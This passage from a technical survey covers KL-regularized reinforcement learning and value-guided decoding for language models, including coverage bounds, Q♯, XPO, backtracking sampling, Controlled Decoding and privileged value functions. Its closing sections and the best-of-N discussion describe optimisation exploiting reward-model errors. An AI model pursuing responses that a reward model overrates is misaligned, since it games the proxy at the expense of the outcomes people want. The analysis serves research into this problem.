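The penalty limits the first part but has no effect on the second. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 5% of the time, but the dataset comes from a weaker model that writes those correct answers 500 times less often. The coefficient is then about $20\times500=10{,}000$. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) points out that the data must also contain every token the reference model allows in the texts that the optimal policy reaches, because the optimal policy gives each of those tokens some probability. Data generated with nucleus sampling, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, break this condition unless the reference model is defined with the same cut-off.

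### The guarantee for Q♯

Q♯ learns from fresh data, in which the steered model writes the opening and the reference model finishes the text. For right-or-wrong rewards, Zhou and colleagues bound how far the steered policies fall short of the optimum. Averaged over $M$ rounds, the shortfall in penalised reward is at most a constant times

$$K\left(\sqrt{\frac{H\,v\,\Lambda}{M}}+\frac{\Lambda}{p_{\min}M}\right).$$

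$K$ is the vocabulary size and $H$ is the response length. $\Lambda$ grows with the logarithm of the number of functions the network can represent. Let $p$ be the chance that the reference model succeeds when it continues from a given text. Then $v$ is the average of $(1-p)/p$ over the texts on which the algorithm trains, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest $p$ over all texts the reference model can write.

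The bound has no coverage coefficient because the algorithm collects its data starting from the steered model's own openings. It also has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, but it becomes infinite whenever the reference model can make a mistake, because a finished wrong answer has no chance of success and makes $p_{\min}$ zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim too much when they conclude that the bound doesn't depend on $\beta$ as long as the reference model is likely enough to solve the problem.

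The paper's more general theorem still gives a finite bound. It replaces $1/p_{\min}$ with the largest value of $e^{(1-Q^*_\beta)/\beta}$, which is $e^{1/\beta}$ for a hopeless text. This value appears in the second term, which shrinks faster than the first as the rounds accumulate. In the first term, the theorem replaces $(1-p)/p$ with the relative variance of $e^{r/\beta}$, which is zero for a hopeless text because its reward is always zero. If the reference model's rewards vary little from every starting text, the first term nearly vanishes, and the total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

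The factor $K$ comes from a difference between the algorithm in the theorem and the one in the experiments. The theoretical version adds a token drawn at random from the entire vocabulary to the opening, and then the reference model takes over. With $K=128{,}000$, $H=500$ and every other quantity set to 1, the first term drops below 1 only after 8 trillion rounds. If the random token came from the 20 candidates that the practical version scores, 200,000 rounds would be enough. The experiments used two large rounds and no random tokens. The theorem therefore shows what makes the problem hard, mainly the reference model's chance of success, but is of little use for deciding how much data to collect.

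### Rates for fixed datasets

Theorists usually ask how many samples a method needs before its penalised reward is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Without a penalty, this number normally grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. With a KL penalty, it can grow as $1/(\beta\epsilon)$, which researchers call a fast rate.

This follows from the derivation of the optimal policy in the first section, where the loss from using another policy was $\beta$ times its divergence from the optimal one. An error of size $\delta$ in the Q-values changes the log-probabilities by about $\delta/\beta$. For small errors, the divergence is about half the square of this change, so the loss is about $\delta^2/(2\beta)$. With $n$ samples, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss shrinks as $1/n$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the fast rate requires 10,000 samples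 and the slow rate a million, ignoring all other factors.

The advantage exists only for the penalised objective. In the analysis of sharp sample complexity, Liu shows that the fast rate begins once $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. Someone who uses the penalty only as a means to optimise the plain reward must make $\beta$ about as small as $\epsilon$ or smaller, which brings back the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate.

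Zhao and colleagues obtained the fast rate for a whole response treated as one choice. Their method estimates the reward function from the data and subtracts a margin that is larger where coverage is worse. Hao and colleagues extended the rate to Q-learning over several steps. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026), a follow-up on fixed datasets, derived rates with a much smaller dependence on the horizon. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the pessimistic margin and learned from preferences.

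In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps or the effective horizon, and $C$ the coverage coefficient. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the size of the function class.

| Result | Main assumptions | Samples needed | Dependence on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One choice per prompt, realizable reward, data from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, pessimism | $D^2_{\pi^*}/(\beta\epsilon)$ | Single policy, linear |
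| Wu and colleagues, offline | One choice per prompt, realizable Bradley-Terry rewards, no pessimism | $e^{2/\beta}\,C/(\beta\epsilon)$ | Linear in how well the data cover $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ |
| Hao and colleagues, plain | Separate value for each state and action, any $\mu$ | $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}H^8SAC/(\beta\epsilon)$ | Single policy, linear |
| Hao and colleagues, pessimistic | Same | $H^7SAC/(\beta\epsilon)$ | Single policy, linear |
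| Liu, fixed dataset | Separate values, random transitions, pessimism, $\beta\ge1.4H$ | $H^3SAC/(\beta\epsilon)$ | Single policy, linear |
| Liu, reference model's data | Same | $H\,\big(H^3SA/(\beta\epsilon)\big)^{1+cH/\beta}$, with $c$ a constant | No assumption |
| Liu, samples on request | Separate values, known rewards, learner can sample after any state and action | $H^3SA/(\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\})$ | None |

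In the results of Hao and colleagues, pessimism removes the exponential factor from the bound. For two steps and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$, in the plain version. The pessimistic version avoids it by subtracting a margin from each value according to how often the data contain that state and action. Both results are upper bounds, so plain Q-learning may do much better in practice. But Liu constructs a case in which estimating the model from the data and solving it without a margin loses a constant fraction of the possible reward, even though the data cover the optimal policy well. In that case, one state has a great many rarely seen actions, and some of them look good by luck. Language models also have many rarely seen actions because their vocabularies are large.

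Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also grows in proportion to $C^{\pi^*}$, so no method can remove the first row's dependence on coverage for every problem. The dependence disappears under some other penalties, such as the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes making a rare response common far more heavily than KL does.

Random transitions weaken the protection that the reference model's data provide. In plain text, the log-ratios of a response add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt, and this total has a ceiling. In a conversation, an unlucky reply lowers the value of the state, and the optimal policy can then depart from the reference model again to recover. The sum of the log-ratios grows by the value lost to bad luck, so the ceiling no longer holds. Liu proves a weaker guarantee. An event with probability $q$ under the optimal policy has a probability of at least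 about $q^{1+cH/\beta}$ under the reference model, up to a constant factor that also depends on $H/\beta$. If the exponent were 1.5, something that happens in 1% of optimal conversations could be as rare as 0.1% in the data. This is where the exponent in the sixth row comes from. (All these results concern the correct soft values, not the risk-seeking ones that the exponential identity gives for random replies.)

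The tabular setting differs from language models in several ways. There are more than $10^{2500}$ texts of 500 tokens, so a rate proportional to the number of states is useless for forecasting. The condition $\beta\ge1.4H$ means the penalty is very strong, since $H$ is also the largest possible total reward. With such a penalty, the optimal policy for generating plain text could at most roughly double the probability of any response. Experiments on language models usually use much weaker penalties. Liu's bounds that hold for every $\beta$ either have an extra factor of $H$ or require a minimum number of samples for each state and action that matters.

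The result in the last row needs no coverage because the learner can request a sample from any state. It also assumes known rewards and unknown transitions. For a single answer the transitions are known too, so the result is relevant mainly to conversations and agents. Its factor of $H^3$ comes from processes that return to the same state many times and repeat the same estimation error. A growing text never returns to an earlier state. When Liu removed the repeated visits from a simulated problem, the error grew as $H^{2.06}$ instead of $H^{3.07}$.

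### What fresh data changes

Collecting new responses during training may not supply the missing ones, because a model that samples from itself finds only what it is already fairly likely to write. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this for online DPO, in which the current model writes two responses per round, an annotator picks the better one and the model trains on all comparisons so far. In the paper's example there are two possible responses, and the reference model rarely writes the better one. For $\beta$ below about 0.087, with constant probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is only 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$, but 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

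Their own method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i).$$

Each $\tilde y_i$ is a response that the reference model wrote, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the term moves probability from these responses to others. At the optimum, a response's scaled log-ratio equals its reward minus the value of the prompt. Lowering the log-ratios of the reference model's responses while the comparisons hold the differences in reward fixed therefore raises the implied value of the prompt. The model then behaves as if better responses existed, and it tries new ones until the comparisons show otherwise. This optimism is the reverse of the pessimism that suits a fixed dataset, and it does little harm when the next round can correct a wrong guess.

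XPO's guarantee depends on coverability instead of the reference model's coverage. Coverability is the all-policy coefficient of the best possible dataset. In the example with two responses it is at most 2, since a dataset with equal numbers of both covers every policy. The number of rounds grows as the coverability coefficient divided by $\epsilon^2$, with no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, though the Bradley-Terry model contributes a factor exponential in the range of the rewards. If a language model's network could represent every distribution over responses, coverability would equal the number of responses and the guarantee would be useless. The guarantee helps only to the extent that the policies the network can represent overlap. The bonus also makes the loss harder to minimise when $\beta$ is small, which is where the benefit should in theory be largest.

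Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why sampling from the current model often works well without a bonus. After one large enough batch, the updated model is closer to the optimal policy and covers it better, so the next batch is more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor each round. They prove this for whole responses, Bradley-Terry preferences and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features.

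A learner that samples only from the original model may need on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons to bring the parameter error below $\epsilon$, where $C$ is now a coverage coefficient for the features. The on-policy learner needs about the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\epsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the distance between the optimal and original parameters. With $C=10{,}000$, $R=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, and ignoring constants, the first learner needs 100 million comparisons and the second needs 1 million. Coverage still determines how large the early batches must be. If the first batch contains no good responses, the learner has nothing to improve on, a problem that XPO addresses. Kim and colleagues also show that mixing in responses chosen in advance to be as informative as possible removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. But choosing them requires optimising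 over all responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text.

Wu and colleagues conclude that exploration bonuses are unnecessary, which seems to contradict Xie and colleagues. In their online algorithm, the current policy generates one response and the reference model another. The algorithm then refits the reward function and adopts the policy that is optimal for it, without raising or lowering the estimated rewards to account for uncertainty. They call this greedy sampling, although the policy remains random. The method works because every policy that could be optimal lies within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model, so the reference model's responses cover all of them. The total shortfall then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

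The two results are compatible because the bound of Wu and colleagues contains $e^{1/\beta}$ as a factor. This factor is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$, where a bonus adds little, but it grows to about $10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$, which makes the bound too large to be useful. In their simulations, which used $\beta=1$ and six possible actions, greedy sampling did about as well as the optimistic methods, with a slightly larger total shortfall. For right-or-wrong rewards, the reference model's success rate $p$ is again the decisive quantity, since at small $\beta$ a learner without a bonus needs roughly $1/p$ attempts to get its first correct answer.

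### Which assumptions hold for language models

Transitions are deterministic by construction for single answers, but not for conversations. The condition that the data come from the reference model holds for the main stage of data collection in Q♯ and the first stage of A*-PO, but generally not for the recorded games and dialogues used to train ILQL.

Developers can measure the success rate $p$ on each prompt, but the usual sample sizes give only a rough estimate. If 16 answers are all wrong, the true rate could be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. It could also be one in a million, which would make the coverage coefficient at small $\beta$ more than 100,000 times as large as it would be at 17%.

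There is direct evidence that coverage matters for real models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the choice among sampled responses when the reward model is imperfect. They measure coverage by the average ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over the target policy's responses, and prove that in the worst case any method loses at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2},$$

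where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. With a coefficient of 20 and a typical error of 0.1, that is 0.11. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ sampling with several language models first rose with $N$ and then fell, as the search reached responses that the reward model overrated. A pessimistic selection rule, based on a chi-squared penalty, prevented the decline.

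Kim and colleagues likewise found on practical alignment tasks that on-policy DPO outperformed DPO trained on fixed data and kept improving from round to round. In a preliminary experiment, XPO used significantly fewer comparisons to match the performance of DPO variants. These results agree with the theory, but they don't measure its coefficients, and the gains could also have causes other than better coverage.

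The assumptions about the network are much harder to check, because nobody knows the true Q-function of a language task. The larger of Q♯'s value networks may have steered better because it came closer to realizability or because it was easier to train. Bootstrapped targets hurt ShiQ and DQO, which could be due to a lack of completeness or to the slow spread of a final reward through a long text. Only proofs and simulations such as Liu's support the fast rates, and the largest problem on which Liu compared theory with measurement was a ring of 100 states.

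## How errors in the estimated values affect the text

A value network makes some error at almost every token, even with good coverage. Steering multiplies each token's reference probability by $e^{\hat Q/\beta}$. An error shared by all candidate tokens cancels out, but if the network overestimates one token's value by $\delta$ relative to the others, that token's odds are too high by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, this factor is 1.1 for an error of 0.01, 1.6 for 0.05 and 7.4 for 0.2.

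### How small errors add up

If every position offers two equally good tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and the network always overrates the same one by 0.01, the model chooses that token 52.5% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Over 500 tokens, it writes that token about 262 times instead of 250, a shift slightly larger than the standard deviation of 11. The table measures the effect in two ways. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the steered and optimal models give to any set of responses. The loss is the shortfall in penalised reward, which equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models.

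| Error per token | Tokens | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.99 | 1.5 |

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* analyses a nearly identical example and proves that the distance grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it nears its maximum.

The responses in this example are no worse, since both tokens are equally good, and the whole loss comes from needless divergence. Other errors do make responses worse. Suppose the reference model has a 0.1% chance at each position of writing a token that ruins the answer. Without steering, it ruins 39% of its 500-token answers. Steering with exact values would almost eliminate such tokens, but a network that wrongly scores them 0.1 above the alternatives raises the share of ruined answers to 74% at $\beta=0.1$.

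It is possible to write down exactly what accumulates. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the network's estimate for an unfinished text, and let $e(s)$ be the amount by which it violates the soft Bellman equation:

$$e(s)=\hat V(s)-\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\hat V(sa)/\beta}.$$

Multiplying the steered probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives

$$\hat\pi(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[r(x,y)+\sum_{t\ge2}e(s_t)\Big]\Big),$$

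provided that the network knows the reward of a finished text. Each violation has the same effect as a false reward for passing through that text, and a long response collects hundreds of them.

If the estimates exactly satisfy the soft Bellman equation for a slightly wrong reward, the sum is zero and only the error in the final reward remains. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that such consistent estimates don't amplify errors with length. A model that stores the values in its own log-ratios, as DPO models do, is always consistent because its probabilities are optimal for some reward, though that reward may be bad. This consistency may explain an earlier finding that such models steer better token by token than separately trained value networks.

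### Going back to undo a mistake

A network's estimates can also reflect a mistake too late. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example with responses made of zeros and ones, where the reward is the share of ones and $\beta$ is one divided by the length. The optimal policy writes a one 73% of the time. If the network's estimate lags by one token, both candidates for the next token always get the same score, and the steered model writes ones half the time, like the reference model. Its penalised reward is 0.12 lower than the optimal policy's, whatever the length. The delayed estimate still shows whether the previous token was a good choice, which would be useful if the model could delete that token.

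The proposed remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), makes this possible. From an unfinished text $s$, it either adds a token or removes the last one, with probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\hat V(sa)/\beta}\ \text{ for adding } a,\qquad e^{\hat V(s)/\beta}\ \text{ for removing the last token.}$$

If the network's value for $s$ is too high, the weights of the continuations of $s$ add up to less than the weight for going back, so VGB probably goes back. With exact values, the two are equal, and VGB moves forward and back equally often. This makes it a random walk, which is why it is slow.

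Errors in the estimated values of unfinished texts don't affect the proportions of finished responses if the walk runs long enough. Multiplying all the weights at a text $s$ by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$, the reference model's probability of writing $s$, gives each link between a text and its extension the same weight in both directions. The walk then spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has only one link, with weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so finished responses appear in exactly the optimal proportions.

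In the two-token example at $\beta=0.1$, suppose the network gives B a value of 0.10 instead of 0.77. Ordinary steering then chooses B 0.7% of the time. VGB, using the same wrong value, eventually returns responses that begin with B at the correct rate of 85%.

The walk may need many steps. The theorem assumes that $e^{\hat V/\beta}$ is within some factor of its true value for every unfinished text and that the final reward is exact. Its bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the length and the fourth power of that factor. In the example the factor is about 800, and its fourth power is about 400 billion. Even a factor of 2, which at $\beta=0.1$ allows an error of only 0.07 in $\hat V$, multiplies the bound by 16. The walk may also stop at an unfinished text, so the total computation needed to get a complete response grows with the cube of the length, though a modified version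 would reduce this to the square.

For a 500-token response, the square of the length is 250,000 steps. If the reference model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, sampling until it succeeds takes 20 attempts on average, or 10,000 tokens. This method also produces the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model does. Backtracking therefore makes sense mainly for tasks where complete successes are very rare.

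A weaker theorem requires the error factors to be small only on average over the optimal policy's responses, and it doesn't need the exact reward. It guarantees only that VGB gives most good responses a probability not much lower than the optimal policy does. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* also proves that a small mean squared error in $\hat Q$ is not enough to give any efficient algorithm a useful guarantee. This is a problem in practice because many value networks are trained to minimise squared error.

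The experiments compare VGB with ordinary steering and with methods that choose among blocks of text. In a synthetic task based on the first example, VGB stayed closer to the optimal distribution, and its advantage grew with length. In another task, the values were hard to learn at some positions and easy at others, and VGB found a correct response faster than ordinary steering. In a third task, a small transformer trained mostly on square brackets had to complete sequences of round brackets. No setting of the block methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

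The evidence on ordinary language models is more limited. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for ordinary steering. The methods did not differ clearly in the types of test or the share of distinct tests. The implementation also stopped at the first finished response instead of running the full number of steps. This saves time, but the theorem's guarantee of exactness no longer applies. VGB usually used more computation than the alternatives.

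### When Controlled Decoding failed on Llama 3

Backtracking can only help if the values contain useful information, and in one experiment they apparently did not. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied Controlled Decoding to Llama3-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained the value network on 10,000 prompts with ten of the model's own responses to each, scored by the Skywork reward model. On 1,000 test prompts, the average reward fell rapidly as they strengthened the steering.

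They then rescored the responses with another reward model, UltraRM, and trained the network again. The reward no longer collapsed, but the best setting improved it by only 0.06, which they consider indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data to 20,000 examples did not help, and neither did other learning rates and network designs. The same procedure had worked on Qwen3-8B, with a modest gain from 2.76 to 3.09.

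Wang and colleagues suggest that the value network failed to generalise because Llama's responses to the test prompts differed too much from its responses to the training prompts. As evidence, they cite ARGS, which applies the reward model directly to unfinished text instead of using a value network. On the same model and data, ARGS raised the Skywork reward from -0.24 to 1.87. This shows that better responses were possible, but not that this mismatch caused the failure, because ARGS avoids every problem of value learning. Comparing the network's errors on training and test prompts would test the explanation more directly.

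Several features of the set-up could also explain the failure:

- The training target was the network's own average estimate one token later. If the network learned each text separately, the 30 passes used for Qwen would carry the final reward back only 30 tokens. More examples would not fix this.
- The value network read only the language model's last hidden state, which serves to predict the next token and may not contain enough information about later quality. Q♯ and Value Augmented Sampling trained a full language model as the value network.
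- All the training responses came from the unsteered model. Steering leads to other texts, and more data from the same source would still not cover them.
- The decoder always took the candidate with the highest score, so any error that changed the ranking changed the text.

Wang and colleagues call the result a fundamental limitation of Controlled Decoding in this setting. A general problem with Llama 3 is unlikely, because Zhou and colleagues found that Controlled Decoding improved a Llama 3 model of the same size on grade-school mathematics, and Liu and colleagues improved Llama-3-8B's dialogue with a separate value network.

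### Steering only where the model is uncertain

If every use of the values adds some error, using them less often should reduce the damage. In the example with two equally good tokens, the distance falls from 0.42 to 0.20 when an error of 0.01 occurs at 100 positions instead of 500. The difficulty is choosing positions where steering does more good than harm.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, use the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution,

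$$-\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s).$$

Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when several are plausible. The paper's method, SIA, steers only when entropy exceeds a threshold and otherwise samples from the reference model. The best threshold was usually about 1, slightly below the entropy of a choice among three equally likely tokens. Steering at high-entropy positions worked better than steering at random positions, at the start of the response, or where the model's attention reached far back in the text.

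For most models, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. The next table compares SIA with steering at every token. GPT-4o rated responses to 100 prompts per benchmark on a scale from 1 to 10. The "instruct" models are the developers' own aligned versions.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Instruct | Every token | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 6.66 | 6.95 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
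| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |

SIA's only sizeable advantage over steering at every token is 0.51, for Qwen3-4B on general instructions. On harmful requests, the two methods are about equal. SIA also can't make up for a weak base model, since Llama-3.2-3B remained far behind its instruct version on both tasks.

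The savings in computation are clearer. Steering at every token means scoring ten candidates with a value model as large as the language model, which takes about ten times as much computation as plain generation. Hu and colleagues found that steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 sampling in most settings, and they estimated that this takes roughly twice the computation of plain generation. That estimate appears to leave out the language model's own pass, which would bring the total to about three times. They also found that, at equal quality with Qwen3-4B, combining SIA with best-of-$N$ sampling took 9.1 seconds, compared with 85.4 for best-of-$N$ alone, but needed 19.7 GB of memory instead of 8.6.

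Hu and colleagues also changed how the value model learns. When they trained every unfinished text to predict the final reward, the values became nearly uniform after the first few tokens. They therefore required only the average of the predictions over a response to match its reward:

$$\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T V_\theta(s_t)-r(x,y)\Big)^2.$$

With steering at every token, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's reward from 3.1 to 5.5 on general instructions and from 13.0 to 16.2 on harmful requests. But the new scores are not values in the usual sense. In a response that ends with a reward of 1, the true values might rise from 0.2 to 1. Their average would be well below 1, so this loss would penalise them even though they are correct. Hu and colleagues show that the scores drop sharply on nonsense words inserted into a response. A true value function would also stay low after the insertion if the damage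 were permanent, so this test favours scores for individual words over estimates of the final reward.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an entropy threshold misses some tokens that have low entropy but large consequences. If the reference model is confidently wrong, SIA doesn't intervene.

### Giving the value function extra information

In 2026, two groups tried to make the values themselves more accurate by giving the value function access to information that the language model does not see. Both used the values for policy gradient training, and both estimated the expected reward under a particular policy instead of Q*.

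Errors do less harm in this role than in steering. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives each token the advantage $r(x,y)-V_\phi(s_t,z)$, where $z$ is extra information. An error in $V_\phi$ makes the gradient noisier but does not change its average, provided that $z$ reveals nothing about the next token beyond what $s_t$ already does. So $z$ can include a reference answer, or other responses to the same prompt with their rewards, but not the rest of the current response or its reward.

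They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and Sudoku. The value function received the correct answer for the puzzles and the solved grid for Sudoku. For the programs, it received the three other responses in the group and their rewards. They compared this with an ordinary value function and with the average reward of the group, as in GRPO.

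The privileged value function gave the highest training reward in all four experiments, including the puzzles with one response per prompt and with eight. Its predictions also explained more of the variation in rewards than the ordinary value function's. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary value function must practically solve the puzzle to judge a move, and smallest on the puzzles with eight responses. In the program task, the privileged value function did better than the group average, while the ordinary one did slightly worse. Each experiment had only two or three runs, and the methods compared with the group average did not use the same amount of computation as it did.

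Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a safeguard called TETHER, which needs no privileged answers. It mixes the value estimate with the average reward of the other responses in the group and chooses the mixture that has best predicted recent rewards. Training starts with the group average alone, so a bad value function does little harm at first. TETHER beat the ordinary value function on all four tasks they tried, but on Sudoku it did worse than the group average alone.

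Manvi and colleagues' in-context value learning method estimates values using other answers to the same problem and their rewards. To measure the accuracy of these estimates, the researchers had the model finish each of 16 solutions eight times from each of nine positions, and used the average reward at each position as the true value.

| Part of the solution | Squared error without other answers | Squared error with them |
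|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A squared error of 0.29 is worse than guessing 0.5 every time, which can never give an error above 0.25 when the values lie between 0 and 1. The test covers only 48 positions in each third, but this error may explain why training that relied entirely on the ordinary values did so poorly. More examples helped, with diminishing returns. Doubling the number of other answers reduced the prediction loss by about 10%.

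Manvi and colleagues also tested giving the value function the response it was evaluating, along with that response's reward. The function then repeated the reward at every position. Its training loss fell to zero, but its values had no correlation with those of the proper method.

More accurate values helped only when training credited each token with the immediate change in value, $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. With $\lambda=0.99$, which also credits a token with later changes, AIME accuracy was 16.6% with the better values and 17.3% with the ordinary ones. For most tokens, this setting in effect averages changes in value over roughly the next 100 tokens, which makes each token's own contribution harder to isolate. Manvi and colleagues instead attribute the result to a high $\lambda$ relying mostly on the final reward, but at 0.99 a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of only 0.00004, and their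 solutions could be up to 32,000 tokens long.

*LE CRITIQUE* keeps training its value function as the policy changes, so the function estimates the current policy's values. Manvi and colleagues train theirs once on stored solutions from the original model and keep it fixed, so its estimates gradually go out of date. Both value functions would need the correct answer or scored sample responses to steer a model on a new question.

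### Value error and reward error

Suppose a network estimated soft Q* perfectly for a reward model $\hat r$. Its values could still be wrong for the reward $r$ that people actually want. The total error splits into two parts:

$$\hat Q-Q^*_{\beta,r}=\big(\hat Q-Q^*_{\beta,\hat r}\big)+\big(Q^*_{\beta,\hat r}-Q^*_{\beta,r}\big).$$

The difference in the first brackets is value error, and the difference in the second is reward error. Better estimation can reduce only the value error. If $\hat r$ is within 0.1 of $r$ for every response, reward error can't exceed 0.1 at any token. But reward models are accurate only on average, and optimisation favours the responses they score inaccurately.

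Reducing value error can make the text worse when the reward is wrong. For example, suppose that half of the reference model's responses are good and get a score of 1, and that nearly all the others get 0. The reward mistakenly gives 1.5 to one bad response, which the reference model writes once in a million times. With perfect values for these scores, the steered model writes the bad response 0.03% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, 4% at $\beta=0.05$ and 97% at $\beta=0.03$. A less accurate value network that had never seen this response might well underrate it, and the steered model would then avoid it by luck.

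The two faults show up differently in experiments. When Wang and colleagues strengthened ARGS steering on Qwen3-8B, the reward model's score rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40%. This suggests reward error, and limiting the reward for any one token reduced it. In the Llama 3 case with the Skywork reward, the reward model's own score fell, so the fault must have been in the values or how they were used. Mathematics problems with known answers largely avoid reward error, so they are the cleanest test of value estimation.

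For open-ended dialogue, reward error can be large. Wang and colleagues had three reward models rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM disagreed with one Skywork model on 31% of response pairs and with another on 40%. Random rankings would disagree on 50%. UltraRM ranked the same response first as the first Skywork model for only 36% of the prompts, and as the second for only 20%.
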